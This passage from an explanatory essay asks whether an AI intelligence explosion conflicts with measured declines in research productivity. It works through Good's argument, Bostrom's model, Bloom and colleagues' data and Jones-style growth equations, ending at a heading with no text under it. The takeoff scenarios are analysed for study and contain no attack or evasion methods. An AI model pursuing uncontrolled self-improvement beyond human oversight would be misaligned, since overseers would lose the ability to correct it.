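# Does an intelligence explosion contradict what is known about technological progress?

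## What an intelligence explosion claims, and what would count as contradicting it

An intelligence explosion is a hypothetical period in which AI systems improve AI research, and so themselves, fast enough that progress keeps accelerating. The statistician Irving John Good described the idea in 1965, and some philosophers and AI researchers have since defended it at length. Critics argue that it conflicts with measurements of research, economic growth and the history of technology. Whether it does depends on how strong the claim is, and on when a pattern in past data contradicts a prediction.

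### Good's argument and the loop

*Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (Good, 1965) defines an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man". Designing machines is one of those activities, so an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. Those machines could design even better ones, and human intelligence would fall far behind. Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century. Nobody did, which counts against his timing but not against his argument.

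The loop is usually called recursive self-improvement. In *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, Ord (2026) applies the term to every case in which AI systems help build their successors, whether humans still do nearly all of the work or none of it. The loop may lead to an explosion, settle at a faster but steady pace, or fizzle out.

Good's argument is that each machine would design a better one, but it leaves open how much better. Suppose the first machine's successor gains 10 points on some measure of ability, the next gains 5, the next 2.5, and so on. Every machine still builds a better one, but the total gain never exceeds 20 points. The philosopher David Chalmers added a premise that would rule out this pattern, namely that increases in intelligence always bring proportionate increases in the ability to design intelligent systems. Thorstad (2024), in *Against the singularity hypothesis*,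 objects that Chalmers bases this premise on a single comparison, between Turing and an average human, taken from the very start of computing, when the easy discoveries had yet to be made. Yudkowsky (2013), in *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics*, defends the possibility of an explosion but also treats the size of the returns as the open question. The outcomes he describes range from an "intelligence fizzle", through a gradual "combustion" in which AI labour slowly raises the growth rate of the whole economy, to a full explosion.

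Good also didn't specify how long each round of improvement takes. Ord calls this the generation time, meaning the time from a better AI system to the successor it helped to build. An example from nuclear physics, which Yudkowsky uses for a related purpose, shows how much generation time matters. In the first artificial chain reaction, in Chicago in 1942, each generation of neutrons was 1.0006 times as large as the one before, and the neutron level doubled every two minutes. It rose that slowly only because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late. Without that delay, the same growth factor would have doubled the level every tenth of a second.

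### Linear, exponential and hyperbolic growth

Linear growth adds the same amount in each period. Exponential growth adds the same percentage, so the quantity doubles at fixed intervals. In hyperbolic growth, the percentage rises with the quantity, so each doubling takes less time than the one before. The formula for hyperbolic growth reaches infinity at a finite date.

The best-known numerical example comes from *Superintelligence* (2014), by the philosopher Nick Bostrom. In that model, as Thorstad reports it, the intelligence of an AI system doubles in 7.5 months, has grown a thousandfold by 17.9 months and approaches infinity at 18 months. The table shows this curve alongside a linear and an exponential curve that also start at 1 and first double at 7.5 months.

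| Growth | Level at 7.5 months | Level at 15 months | Level at 17.9 months | Time to grow a thousandfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 2 | 3 | 3.4 | about 624 years |
| Exponential | 2 | 4 | 5.2 | about 6 years |
| Hyperbolic (Bostrom's model) | 2 | about 8 | about 1,000 | 17.9 months |

At 15 months the hyperbolic curve is only twice as high as the exponential one. Less than three months later it is almost two hundred times as high. An observer with only the first year's noisy data would struggle to tell the two apart.

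Bostrom offered these numbers as an illustration, and they depend on generous assumptions. They assume that the AI initially contributes as much to its own improvement as all the humans do, and that the humans keep up their effort. They also assume that a given amount of effort produces the same percentage improvement however advanced the system has become. This last assumption would be false if research productivity fell, meaning that each unit of effort produced less proportional progress.

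Exponential growth can be slow. Thorstad calculates that a quantity growing at 2 percent a year takes almost 350 years to grow a thousandfold, and that one doubling every two years takes twenty. Most models of an intelligence explosion therefore use faster-than-exponential growth.

If a growth formula reaches infinity at some date, that date is a mathematical singularity, and the formula must fail before then. Thorstad cites a famous example from 1960, when Heinz von Foerster and colleagues fitted a hyperbola to world population and found that it would become infinite by 2026. It is now 2026, and the population is a little over 8 billion. Thorstad concludes that fast growth tends to slow down, so a defender of the explosion has to show why it would last. Ord is more sympathetic to such formulas. He doubts that anyone in the field expects a real quantity to reach infinity; the claim is that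 a hyperbola may fit some stretch of the path better than an exponential does. If the ceiling is many orders of magnitude above the starting point, capability could increase enormously even if the formula held only briefly. Both points seem right. The fact that nothing grows forever is no objection to an intelligence explosion, but someone has to work out where the growth would stop, using evidence other than the formula.

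Whether progress looks linear or exponential can depend on how it is measured. Chess programs have improved roughly linearly on the Elo scale, the standard rating system for players. But Elo is a logarithm of playing strength, as Ord points out, so the same improvement is exponential when measured by the odds of beating a fixed opponent. Intelligence is harder to measure, since "a thousand times more intelligent" has no agreed meaning. Much of the recent modelling avoids this problem by tracking efficiency, defined as how much AI research labour a given amount of computing power can supply.

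### Three strengths of the claim

People use the phrase "intelligence explosion" for claims that differ enormously in what they require.

The most modest claim is compressed progress, meaning that several years of AI progress, at the earlier pace, happen within one calendar year. This does not require hyperbolic growth. Ord notes that if AI made research ten times as fast and changed nothing else about the curve, each year would bring a decade of progress. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (MacAskill and Moorhouse, 2025) illustrates a tenfold speed-up in technology as a whole by compressing the century after 1925 into ten years. People would then first walk on the Moon in mid-1929, and around 200 days would separate the discovery of nuclear fission from the first test of an atomic bomb. Strictly speaking, a single speed-up of this kind is not an explosion, because progress stops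 accelerating once it reaches the new pace. It would still strain governments and companies, because people would have a tenth of the time to notice problems and respond.

A sustained software intelligence explosion is a much larger claim. In this scenario, better algorithms, data and training methods drive accelerating progress over many orders of magnitude on a fixed stock of computer chips. Davidson, Hadshar and MacAskill call the software loop the classic scenario in *Three types of intelligence explosion*. *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?*, also published by Forethought, says that software progress alone "could plausibly" bring faster and faster advances once AI can fully automate AI research. Thorstad disputes a similar claim, which does not hold the chips fixed but also requires growth to last until machines are as far above the cleverest human as that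 human is above a mouse.

Another claim is that takeoff happens within days, with AI going from roughly human ability to far beyond it in about a week or less. According to Thorstad, Bostrom calls a takeoff fast if it takes minutes, hours or days and moderate if it takes months or years, and thinks it highly likely that one or the other will occur. Yudkowsky allows for anything from years to seconds. Bostrom's own numerical model runs to infinity, but it takes a year and a half, so it counts as moderate.

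Generation time matters most for the claim that takeoff could happen within days. Ord gives examples of possible loops that take seconds (an AI rewriting the software scaffolding around it), months (improving the main training process) and decades (developing a successor to today's most advanced chip-printing technology). He expects the fastest loops to run out of improvements soon if everything else stays the same. If every real advance needed a new training run, and every run took at least three months, takeoff within days would be impossible. Compressed progress would still be possible, because four successive generations could fit into a year. A sustained software intelligence explosion might still be possible too, depending on how much each generation gained and how long the gains continued.

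An argument can therefore refute one of these claims without affecting another, and critics sometimes acknowledge this. Thorstad grants that diminishing research productivity may not severely threaten progress "a hop, skip or a jump beyond current knowledge". His objection concerns its compounded effect over many cycles.

### Contradicting, making less likely, being silent

A regularity is a pattern in past data. It holds under the conditions in which people observed it, and it need not be a law. It contradicts a scenario in which those conditions still hold but the usual result doesn't follow. If only some of the conditions still hold, or nobody knows whether they do, the regularity makes the scenario less likely, by a little or a lot. If the scenario removes a condition on which the pattern depended, the regularity gives no reason to expect either the old result or a new one.

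Suppose a woman has driven the same 20 kilometres to work at eight every morning for five years, and it has always taken her about forty minutes. If she says she will do it in ten tomorrow, with the same car, road and hour, her record contradicts her. If she plans to leave at five in the morning instead, she will avoid the rush-hour traffic, but the distance and the speed limits will be the same. Twenty-five minutes is then quite believable, but ten is still very unlikely because she would have to average 120 kilometres an hour. If she plans to take a new railway line that opens tomorrow, her driving times don't show how long the trip will take, and she needs other evidence, such as a timetable, to support her claim of ten minutes.

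Economists call this problem the Lucas critique, which Yudkowsky brings into this debate. The Phillips curve described a trade-off between unemployment and inflation, based on data from a time when the American central bank was trying to moderate inflation. When the bank let inflation rise to lower unemployment, employers and workers came to expect the inflation, and the curve shifted. Robert Lucas concluded in 1976 that one cannot predict the effect of a new policy from a pattern that depended on the old one.

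Yudkowsky applies the same argument to Moore's law, the trend by which computing power has doubled every couple of years or less. Human engineers, thinking at a constant speed, produced that trend. If the engineers were programs running on the chips, he sees no reason to expect the doubling time to stay the same. A mind that ran a million times as fast as a human one would get through a year of thought in about 31 seconds, and it would be strange if its next chip still took eighteen months. How much faster the chip would arrive depends on how much of the eighteen months goes into thinking and how much into building factories and waiting for experiments, which a faster mind cannot simply skip. The old doubling time is therefore a poor forecast for such a world, though the historical record is still evidence of how hard chips are to improve.

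The argument that a past pattern no longer applies because conditions have changed is open to abuse. The economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky's opponent in a long-running debate on the subject, warned that people always find reasons why the present case is exceptional, and gave the dotcom boom as an example. The future always differs from the past in some way, so if any difference were enough to dismiss a pattern, no past pattern could count as evidence against a prediction. The argument holds only if the pattern depended on the condition that changed.

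The disagreement is often about whether the conditions behind a past pattern would still hold. Thorstad argues that ideas get harder to find because researchers take the easy ones first. If he is right, the difficulty comes from the problems rather than from who works on them, so it would remain if AI replaced human researchers. But that replacement would greatly change the supply of researchers, since people can copy a program but not a scientist. We could then no longer expect a pattern that depended on slow growth in the research workforce to continue. Each pattern therefore needs to be examined separately.

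Critics appeal mainly to three patterns: research yields less per unit of effort as fields mature, rich economies have grown at a steady rate for a long time, and most technologies improve without sudden jumps. Defenders point to partial precedents, which are past cases that share some of the features that are supposed to make an explosion possible. The main ones are the evolution of human intelligence, the build-up of culture from one generation to the next, and AlphaZero, a DeepMind program that learned chess, Go and the Japanese game shogi by playing against itself.

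## Measurements of research productivity: are ideas getting harder to find?

Bostrom's model of an explosion assumed that a given amount of effort brings the same percentage improvement however advanced a system has become. Economists have often assumed the same about whole economies. In Paul Romer's 1990 model, for instance, a fixed number of researchers can keep an economy growing at a constant rate forever. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2017) tested the assumption and found it false in almost every case. The final version appeared in the *American Economic Review* in 2020, and most arguments about diminishing returns to research now start from it.

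### Growth per researcher

The method rests on a simple identity:

growth rate = research productivity × number of researchers

This is true by definition, because research productivity here means growth divided by the number of researchers. The claim that research productivity stays constant, however, can be false. If it were constant, doubling the number of researchers would double the growth rate.

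For the US economy, Bloom and colleagues measured research output as growth in total factor productivity, the part of economic growth that extra labour and capital don't account for. They measured research effort by dividing national investment in research and other intellectual products, such as software and books, by the average earnings of men with at least four years of college. This gives an "effective number of researchers", the number of graduates that the money could have hired. Without the division, measured effort would rise whenever wages rose, even if nobody hired another scientist.

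Research effort by this measure has risen 23-fold since the 1930s, while growth has fallen somewhat, so research productivity has fallen 41-fold. That is a decline of more than 5 percent a year, or a halving about every 13 years. Most of the decline comes from the rise in effort, since slower growth contributes less than a factor of two.

National totals can mislead, however. Suppose an economy doubles both its researchers and the number of different products it makes. Each product then has as many researchers as before, and research on each may be as productive as ever. Several economists raised this objection in the late 1990s, and *Recipes and Economic Growth*, a set of lecture slides (Jones 2022), gives it as the reason for writing the paper by Bloom and colleagues. To answer it, they had to measure research on single products.

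### Chip density, worked through

Their best-known case is Moore's law in its original form: the number of transistors on a chip doubles about every two years. That is continuous growth of about 35 percent a year, which Bloom and colleagues treat as constant from 1971 to 2014. To measure research effort, they added up the relevant research spending of 30 chipmakers and 11 makers of chip equipment from around the world, then divided the total by the wage of skilled workers. By this measure, effort in 2014 was 18 times its 1971 level.

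Research productivity was therefore 35 ÷ 1 = 35 in 1971 and 35 ÷ 18 = 1.9 in 2014. Over those 43 years it fell by just under 7 percent a year, halving about every ten years. If productivity had stayed at its 1971 level, 18 times as many researchers would have produced 18 times the growth rate, and by 2014 chip density would have been doubling about every 40 days.

The factor of 18 depends on which research spending is counted. When Bloom and colleagues weighted each firm's spending by the share of its patents that concerned semiconductors, research productivity fell 8-fold. A broader count of spending gave a 26-fold fall. Intel's spending alone gave a 347-fold fall, but Intel was tiny in 1971, with 0.4 percent of the industry's research spending.

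The annual rate of decline in research productivity overstates how hard chips are to improve. Density doubled about 21 and a half times in those 43 years, a roughly three-million-fold increase. Research effort rose 18-fold, so each doubling took on average only about 14 percent more researchers than the one before. In the US economy as a whole, each doubling of productivity raised the effort needed for further growth roughly tenfold. Bloom and colleagues conclude that diminishing returns are much milder in chips than in the wider economy. Research productivity in chips fell quickly because density doubled so many times, which was possible because the industry kept hiring more researchers.

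An intelligence explosion depends on how much research effort each doubling of the technology requires. Faster progress would use up the easy ideas sooner, so research productivity could fall very steeply per year even while progress accelerated. Progress would keep accelerating only if each doubling increased research effort by more than the next doubling required. For chips, the required increase is fourteen percent, which is a low threshold, but AI software needs its own estimates.

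### Crops, medicine and firms

The other cases are less tidy. The table gives a selection of the results from Bloom and colleagues.

| Case | Period | Rise in effort | Research productivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| US economy | 1930s–2000s | 23-fold | fell 41-fold |
| Chip density | 1971–2014 | 18-fold | fell 18-fold |
| Corn yields, seed research only | 1969–2009 | 23-fold | fell 52-fold |
| Corn yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 5-fold | fell 12-fold |
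| Cotton yields, with crop protection | 1969–2009 | 1.7-fold | rose 1.7-fold |
| New drugs | 1970–2014 | 9-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Cancer deaths, per clinical trial | 1975–2006 | 14-fold | fell 5-fold |
| Heart disease deaths, per clinical trial | 1968–2011 | 24-fold | fell 25-fold |
| Sales of 469 listed US firms | three decades | 4-fold | fell 9-fold |

For crops, output is the growth in yield per acre, which averaged about 1.5 percent a year for corn, soybeans, cotton and wheat. Effort is public and private research spending, either on seeds alone or on pesticides and herbicides as well. The choice of definition greatly affects the results, and on the wider one cotton research became more productive. Yields depend on weather and pests too, but according to an OECD review, growth in broader measures of American farm productivity has also slowed, in a way that a changing climate or pests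 cannot easily explain.

Bloom and colleagues measured the output of drug research by counting new drugs approved by the US Food and Drug Administration. By this measure, research productivity had fallen 11-fold by 2007 and then partly recovered. Because the count gives minor and major drugs equal weight, they also estimated the years of life saved by falling death rates, and measured research effort by the number of medical publications. Each publication of a cancer trial corresponded to more than eight years of life saved per 100,000 people in 1985, but just over one in 2006. Between 1975 and the mid-1980s, however, research productivity for cancer had risen substantially. Bloom and colleagues infer that in some fields ideas may at first get easier to find, and only later get harder.

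The firm data are broader but cruder. They compare a company's research spending with the growth of its sales, market value, workforce or sales per worker, all of which can change for reasons unrelated to research. Across these measures, research productivity fell by an average of about 9 percent a year. The main sample excludes decades in which a firm shrank, but when Bloom and colleagues included those firms, with their growth set to a minimum of 1 percent, research productivity still fell six- to eightfold over three decades. The decline is much slower by another measure, the percentage by which a firm's revenue rises when it spends 1 percent more on research. Knott and Vinokurova (2021) report in *The Impact of Corporate Research Labs on Firms RD Productivity* that this percentage has fallen by an average of 1.4 percent a year.

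### An "idea" is a percentage gain

The title "Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?" can be misread, because Bloom and colleagues define an idea as something that improves a technology by a fixed percentage. They say "Is exponential growth getting harder to achieve?" would be a more accurate title.

Research productivity in chips rose rather than fell if it is defined as the absolute increase in density per researcher. If density in 1971 was 1 unit, it rose by 1 unit over the next two years and by about 1.5 million units between 2012 and 2014, when there were 18 times as many researchers. Each researcher therefore added about 80,000 times as many transistors to a chip as a researcher in the early 1970s. Chip progress didn't slow down in absolute or percentage terms over this period. The industry kept density doubling on schedule by employing more and more researchers.

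Percentage gains are the right measure for judging an intelligence explosion, because the claim is that the growth rate itself will rise. The commentator in Equitable Growth's *Should-Read*, a note from an American think tank, asks why they should be the benchmark, and Bloom and colleagues evidently agreed that another measure made more sense for drugs, where they counted approvals. But researchers can add more transistors than ever without being able to double the number any faster.

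A more serious objection to measuring ideas by economic growth is that an invention has to pass through firms, markets and regulators before it shows up in productivity. In *Growth is Getting Harder to Find, Not Ideas*, Fort, Goldschlag and colleagues (2026) used census records of American private employers from 1977 to 2021 to measure separately how many patents firms got for their research spending and how much firms grew when their patents grew. Patents per research dollar rose. Within a given firm, 1 percent more research spending went with 0.26 percent more patents at the start of the period and 0.48 percent more near the end. Heavily cited and breakthrough patents showed no decline either. The link between patents and growth held steady, but the part of firms' growth that patents did not predict fell.

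If Fort and colleagues are right, much of the decline in the national figures has little to do with discovery. New ideas might instead have become harder to sell, as the subtitle of the Asterisk magazine essay *Ideas Aren’t Getting Harder to Find* suggests. That would not obviously help the case for rapid growth from AI. Economic Innovation Group's *AI and the Real Bottlenecks to Growth* argues that if the only problem is a low yield per researcher, adding many AI researchers would solve it, but if the constraint lies elsewhere, more researchers may not help much.

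Patents are an imperfect measure too. Fort and colleagues acknowledge that patents capture only some ideas, and that unpatented ideas may be the ones that have become harder to find. Their finding also has little bearing on the chip result. Transistor density is a property of the product, so slow adoption elsewhere in the economy can't explain why each doubling took more engineers. Since an explosion in AI software would at first depend on how fast the technology itself improves, the chip result is more relevant than the national one.

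### Does more spending mean more effort?

Research budgets may be a poor guide to how much useful research people do, but a reanalysis on the blog Nintil found no plausible way to analyze the data that would make research productivity constant. The blogger suspected that Intel, by far the biggest spender, had simply become inefficient. Its rival AMD had improved its processors much more for each dollar. The blogger then dropped Intel and kept only the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC and the firms that supply chipmaking equipment, to separate the work of fitting more transistors onto a chip from the work of designing what they do. Effective research effort still rose about eightfold between 1995 and 2015. Dividing spending by consumer prices instead of wages gave almost the same figure.

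The extra researchers may also have been less able than the first ones, or repeated each other's work. Dividing by wages partly corrects for ability, because weaker researchers earn less, although pay tracks ability only loosely in universities. To allow for duplication, Bloom and colleagues recalculated everything on the assumption that doubling the number of researchers multiplies their useful effort by only about 1.7. This reduced the estimated decline in research productivity for chips from 6.8 to 5.1 percent a year. No such correction can eliminate the decline, because chip density grew at a constant rate while the number of researchers rose. Unless the additional researchers contributed nothing, growth per unit of useful effort must have fallen.

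Research productivity has fallen in Germany and China as well as in the United States. *A Global Decline in Research Productivity?* (Boeing and Hünermund, 2020) applied the firm-level method to both countries. In German firms, research productivity fell by an average of 5.2 percent a year, with estimates ranging from 2.4 to 7.8 percent depending on the measure of output. In Chinese firms, the average decline was almost 24 percent a year, which halves productivity about every three years.

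The Chinese number is less alarming than it looks because effective research effort in the Chinese firms was growing by more than 20 percent a year, and few companies could raise their growth rates that fast, however good their research. In the latest decade the decline was 7.3 percent a year. As with chips, research productivity fell fastest where effort rose fastest, which is a reason not to project any of these annual rates onto a world with a very different supply of researchers.

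### Harder ideas or worse institutions?

None of these measurements shows why research productivity has fallen. *Something Is Getting Harder To Find But It's Not Ideas*, a blog post, compares the economy to a car that burns more and more fuel without accelerating any faster. The car may be subject to some law of diminishing returns, but it may also be climbing a hill, or the engine may need repairs. In the equations that Bloom and colleagues use, growth depends on how well researchers work together, how much each new idea adds to output, and how quickly ideas get harder to find. Many combinations of the three fit the same data, but Bloom and colleagues attribute the whole decline to ideas getting harder to find. They also mention other possible causes, including companies doing research mainly to defend their market position and cuts in public funding for basic science.

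Institutional decline could explain all of the fall in research productivity only if it were strangely uniform, affecting seed breeders, chipmakers and cancer researchers, in Germany as well as America, and going back to the 1930s in the US data. The psychiatrist and blogger Scott Alexander, whom Nintil quotes, thinks we should have expected steady progress from exponentially growing effort, because researchers make the easiest discoveries first. His explanation seems better for most of the fall in chip research productivity, though institutions could well account for part of the fall in other fields.

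The cause matters because harder problems would slow AI researchers too, while other causes might not. For example, Bloom and colleagues cite evidence that inventors now get their first patent at a later age and work in larger teams, apparently because they have more to learn before they reach the frontier. An AI system can pass its knowledge on to a copy at once, so the need to learn more would slow AI researchers much less.

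### Chollet's argument from linear progress

Before these measurements existed, the AI researcher François Chollet used diminishing returns to argue directly against an intelligence explosion. *The Singularity is not coming* (Chollet, 2012) starts from the claim that the number of scientists grew roughly tenfold every fifty years in the twentieth century, but that physics advanced no more between 1940 and 1990 than between 1890 and 1940. Chollet argues that science already improves its own tools and methods, and that even with this feedback and exponentially growing resources, it progresses only linearly.

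Chollet illustrates the cause with a simulation. A field contains 100 possible discoveries, each with a random impact and requiring a random amount of effort. Researchers arrive one after another, and each puts a fixed amount of effort into the remaining discoveries with the most impact. Averaged over 100 runs, the first researcher achieves an impact of 801, the second 310 and the third 246. Chollet then imagines an AI that uses each discovery to speed up its search for the next. If the impact of successive discoveries shrinks by a constant factor, the AI's total knowledge approaches a ceiling, its search speed levels off, and its rate of progress falls towards zero. It could still make linear progress if its computing resources grew exponentially.

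The conclusion follows from the assumptions, but it is largely built into them. A finite pool of discoveries must run out, and an AI whose gains shrink by a constant factor must stall, like the machines that gained 10 points, then 5, then 2.5. The three figures from the simulation don't fit a constant factor very well: impact falls by 61 percent from the first researcher to the second but by only 21 percent from the second to the third. Chollet also allows that progress could be exponential at first if there were enough big discoveries to make. Defenders and critics of an explosion disagree about how long that early phase could last.

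The claim that science progresses linearly is an impression, and as with chess ratings, whether progress looks linear depends on the scale. American life expectancy has risen in a nearly straight line since 1950, by 1.8 years per decade, while chip density grew exponentially. The solid part of Chollet's argument is that keeping up a given pace takes ever more effort, which Bloom and colleagues later measured.

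Yudkowsky, who co-founded the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), answered a later version of the argument in MIRI's *A reply to Francois Chollet on intelligence explosion* (2017). He broadly accepts that recent scientific progress has been linear. In his view, this is because human organisations obstruct their own work, and because human brains can't hold all that is known and must relearn it from scratch every generation. People also pool their abilities poorly. In 1999 Garry Kasparov won a chess game against thousands of opponents who coordinated their moves online. A single AI system with more processing power might avoid such losses, but Yudkowsky still doesn't expect a proportional gain. He suggests that if researchers thought a thousand times as fast, progress might be fifty times as fast.

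Kasparov's game is evidence of how poorly many people work together at one time. Such coordination losses alone don't explain why the chip industry needed more researchers for each successive doubling. Bureaucracy that grew worse every decade could explain it, but Yudkowsky offers no measurement of that. His objection to Chollet's inference from human science to AI is stronger, because AI differs from human researchers in copying, speed and memory, and these differences affect the supply of research effort.

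### Researchers from outside the loop

The measured decline in chip research productivity already includes the effect of better tools. Engineers in 2014 designed chips on far more powerful computers than engineers had in 1971, yet growth per engineer still fell 18-fold. Anyone who expects AI to speed up research merely by being a better tool therefore has to explain why it would help more than earlier tools did.

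But a better chip could not become an engineer. Better chips brought in revenue that paid for larger research teams, and companies had to staff those teams with people who had taken two decades or more to grow up and train. In the simple growth model that Jones fits to this evidence, researchers are a fixed share of a population whose growth rate doesn't depend on technology. The measurements are good evidence that improvement gets harder as a technology advances. However, they include no case in which the improved product was itself an additional researcher, so predicting that case takes an equation in which the technology supplies its own research workforce.

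## What growth theory predicts when AI does the research

Most attempts to write such an equation start from a growth model by the economist Charles Jones. Romer's earlier model implied that an economy with twice as many researchers would grow twice as fast. Jones (1995) argued that the growth records of industrialised countries contradicted this prediction, and modified the model to fit them. In his version, the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which limits how fast the number of researchers can rise.

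### Jones's equation

In the notation that Ord uses, the central equation is:

Ȧ = δ L^λ A^(1−β)

A is the level of technology, and Ȧ is how much it improves per unit of time. L is the number of researchers, and δ is a constant that reflects how productive each of them is. The exponent λ, which is at most 1, captures the "stepping on toes" effect, in which people who do research at the same time duplicate some of each other's work. If λ is 0.5, for instance, doubling progress takes four times as many researchers. The exponent β, which is greater than 0, captures the "fishing out" effect, in which later improvements are harder to find than earlier ones. The larger β is, the faster the difficulty increases.

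Dividing both sides by A turns absolute progress into a growth rate:

growth rate = δ L^λ A^(−β)

With a fixed number of researchers, A is the only variable on the right-hand side that changes, and the growth rate falls as A rises. Each doubling of the technology takes 2^β times as long as the one before. If β is 1 and the first doubling takes a year, the next ones take two, four and eight years. The technology keeps improving, but a fixed group of researchers can't sustain even exponential growth. Romer's model is the special case in which β is zero.

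Steady growth therefore needs a growing number of researchers. The growth rate stays constant when the gain from extra researchers exactly offsets the extra difficulty, which happens when:

growth rate of A = (λ/β) × growth rate of L

The chip industry kept density doubling on schedule in just this way.

### When software supplies the researchers

Suppose now that AI systems can do everything that human AI researchers do. The amount of research labour then depends on how much computing power is available, C, and on how many AI researchers each unit of it can run. If A stands for that efficiency, then:

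L = C × A

Doubling A means that the same chips can run twice as many AI researchers. Putting this into the growth-rate equation gives:

growth rate = δ (C × A)^λ A^(−β) = δ C^λ A^(λ−β)

A software intelligence explosion holds C fixed, so whether growth speeds up depends only on the exponent λ−β. Each doubling of A doubles the workforce, which multiplies the growth rate by 2^λ, but it also makes further improvements harder, which divides the growth rate by 2^β. If λ is larger than β, the growth rate rises with every doubling, and growth is hyperbolic. If λ is smaller, the growth rate falls, and if the two are equal, growth stays exponential.

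The condition for acceleration is therefore that λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the returns to research, r, meaning the number of times the technology doubles for each doubling of cumulative research effort. Tadepalli (2026), in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion*, shows the connection by integrating Jones's equation: A^β grows in step with cumulative research, once one allows for duplication. Without duplication, twice as much cumulative research eventually means twice as high a value of A^β, so A itself doubles 1/β times. Duplication lowers the figure to λ/β. (Ord uses the letter r for the whole exponent 1+λ−β in the equation for Ȧ. It passes 1 at the same point.)

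The derivation still holds if ideas get harder to find. Suppose λ = 1 and β = 0.5, so r = 2. After ten doublings of efficiency, the same chips run 1,024 times as many AI researchers. Research productivity has fallen 32-fold, more than it has in chip development since 1971, but the growth rate is 32 times as high as at the start.

Other models lead to the same kind of threshold. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two effects of better algorithms on the search for still better ones. The direct effect is to make the next improvement easier or harder to find, and the indirect effect is to make the AI systems that do research more capable. The strength of each effect is the percentage by which progress changes when algorithms improve by 1 percent. In traditional industries, the direct effect alone is well below 1, which is why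 growth there needs ever more researchers. Progress accelerates by itself if the two effects add up to more than 1. Cunningham and colleagues conclude that Good was wrong to think an explosion would "unquestionably" follow once machines could design better machines.

The threshold doesn't depend on the amount of computing power, C. A larger C raises the growth rate at every level of technology but leaves the exponent unchanged. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement* (Burtsev, 2026) gets a similar result from a different model, in which more computing power, money or staff speeds up AI progress without making it self-amplifying. Fast progress is therefore weak evidence that r is above 1. A loop that has just crossed the threshold may also amplify its gains so slowly that nobody can distinguish them from ordinary progress.

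### The toy model with papers

Forethought's report on the software explosion, by Daniel Eth and Tom Davidson, illustrates the threshold with a toy model. The model starts with one AI system that can do all the work of a software researcher and writes one paper a month. After two papers, efficiency has doubled, so the same hardware can run two such systems. The pace after that depends on how many papers the next doubling requires.

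| Doubling | AI researchers | Papers, if each doubling takes 3 times as many | Months | Papers, if each doubling takes 1.5 times as many | Months |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | 1 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Second | 2 | 6 | 3 | 3 | 1.5 |
| Third | 4 | 18 | 4.5 | 4.5 | 1.1 |
| Fourth | 8 | 54 | 6.8 | 6.8 | 0.8 |

Even if each doubling of the AI workforce takes more papers than the last, progress can either slow down or speed up. Suppose the first doubling takes two months. If the number of papers needed triples each time, each doubling takes 50 percent longer than the last and progress slows. If the number doubles each time, every doubling takes two months and growth is exponential. If the number rises by half each time, each doubling takes three quarters as long as the last. The doubling times then add up to 2 ÷ (1 − 0.75) = 8 months, at which point the formula reaches infinity.

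The same reasoning works for any value of r. Ignoring duplication, each doubling requires 2^(1/r) times as much research as the last, but twice as many researchers do it, so it takes 2^(1/r − 1) times as long. The tripling case corresponds to an r of about 0.63 and the explosive case to about 1.7. Forethought also gives two examples that start from a doubling time of one month. With r = 0.7, each doubling takes 35 percent longer than the last, so the first five take 30, 41, 55, 74 and 100 days. With r = 3, each takes 63 percent as long as the last, so the first five take 30, 19, 12, 7.6 and 4.8 days.

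Even in the slowing case, progress is fast at first. Five doublings in 300 days make the software about 32 times as efficient. Forethought guessed in 2025 that this was roughly comparable to the yearly progress of the best AI systems at the time, including gains from more and better chips.

### Thorstad's objection

Thorstad objects that growing difficulty is "a feature of problems, not agents", so replacing human researchers with AI wouldn't remove it. He argues that even a small decline in research productivity would become very large when compounded over many cycles of self-improvement.

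The derivation supports his account of where the difficulty comes from. β describes the problem, so it stays the same when AI labour replaces human labour. This refutes arguments that treat difficulty as constant, such as Bostrom's numerical model. It also refutes the idea that an explosion must follow as soon as AI can do the research, because β could be larger than λ.

The argument about compounding is weaker, because the workforce compounds over the same cycles. Suppose that each doubling of efficiency lowers research productivity by 10 percent, and that twice as many AI researchers do only 20 percent more useful work because they duplicate each other's efforts. Each cycle then multiplies the growth rate by 1.2 × 0.9 = 1.08. After fifty cycles, research productivity has fallen by more than 99 percent, but growth is about 47 times as fast. If each cycle lowered research productivity by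 20 percent, the multiplier would be 0.96, and after fifty cycles growth would have slowed to an eighth of its original rate. Compounding magnifies whichever effect is stronger, so one can't tell from the number of cycles alone whether growth will speed up or slow down.

Thorstad explains in a footnote that his claim concerns what "fixed research inputs" produce. He is right about fixed inputs, since Jones's equation then implies slowing growth for any β above zero. But in an explosion, the inputs grow along with the technology. Jaime Sevilla of the research group Epoch AI made a related point in a comment on *Summary* (Harris, 2024), an Effective Altruism Forum post outlining Thorstad's paper. He said that standard growth models can produce hyperbolic growth even with strong diminishing returns. Thorstad replied that diminishing returns aren't "a decisive obstacle", since one can always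 assume stronger growth to make up for them. He considers them one of several reasons to demand a strong argument before believing in an explosion. That demand is reasonable, but it doesn't settle whether r is above or below 1.

A better version of the objection is that r may change, because the derivation treats λ and β as constants and they need not be. Forethought accepts that r must eventually fall to zero, because software can presumably achieve only so much on a fixed stock of chips. Thorstad complains that Chalmers relied on evidence from a single point on the curve, and the same complaint applies to any value of r estimated from a decade or two of data. Ord is much more sympathetic to explosion models but agrees that, without strong assumptions about the shape of the curve, measurements over a limited range can neither establish nor rule out an explosion. In Burtsev's model, a loop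 can amplify its own gains for a while and then stop doing so as the available improvements run out, unless a new architecture or scientific advance opens up more.

Historically, r has sometimes stayed above 1 for a long time and sometimes been far below 1. The figures from Bloom and colleagues imply an average r of about 5 for chips between 1971 and 2014, because density doubled about 21.5 times while research effort doubled about four times. For the whole American economy, they imply an r of about 0.3. The same equation describes both cases, so we can only learn which one AI software resembles more by measuring AI software.

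### More copies or better researchers?

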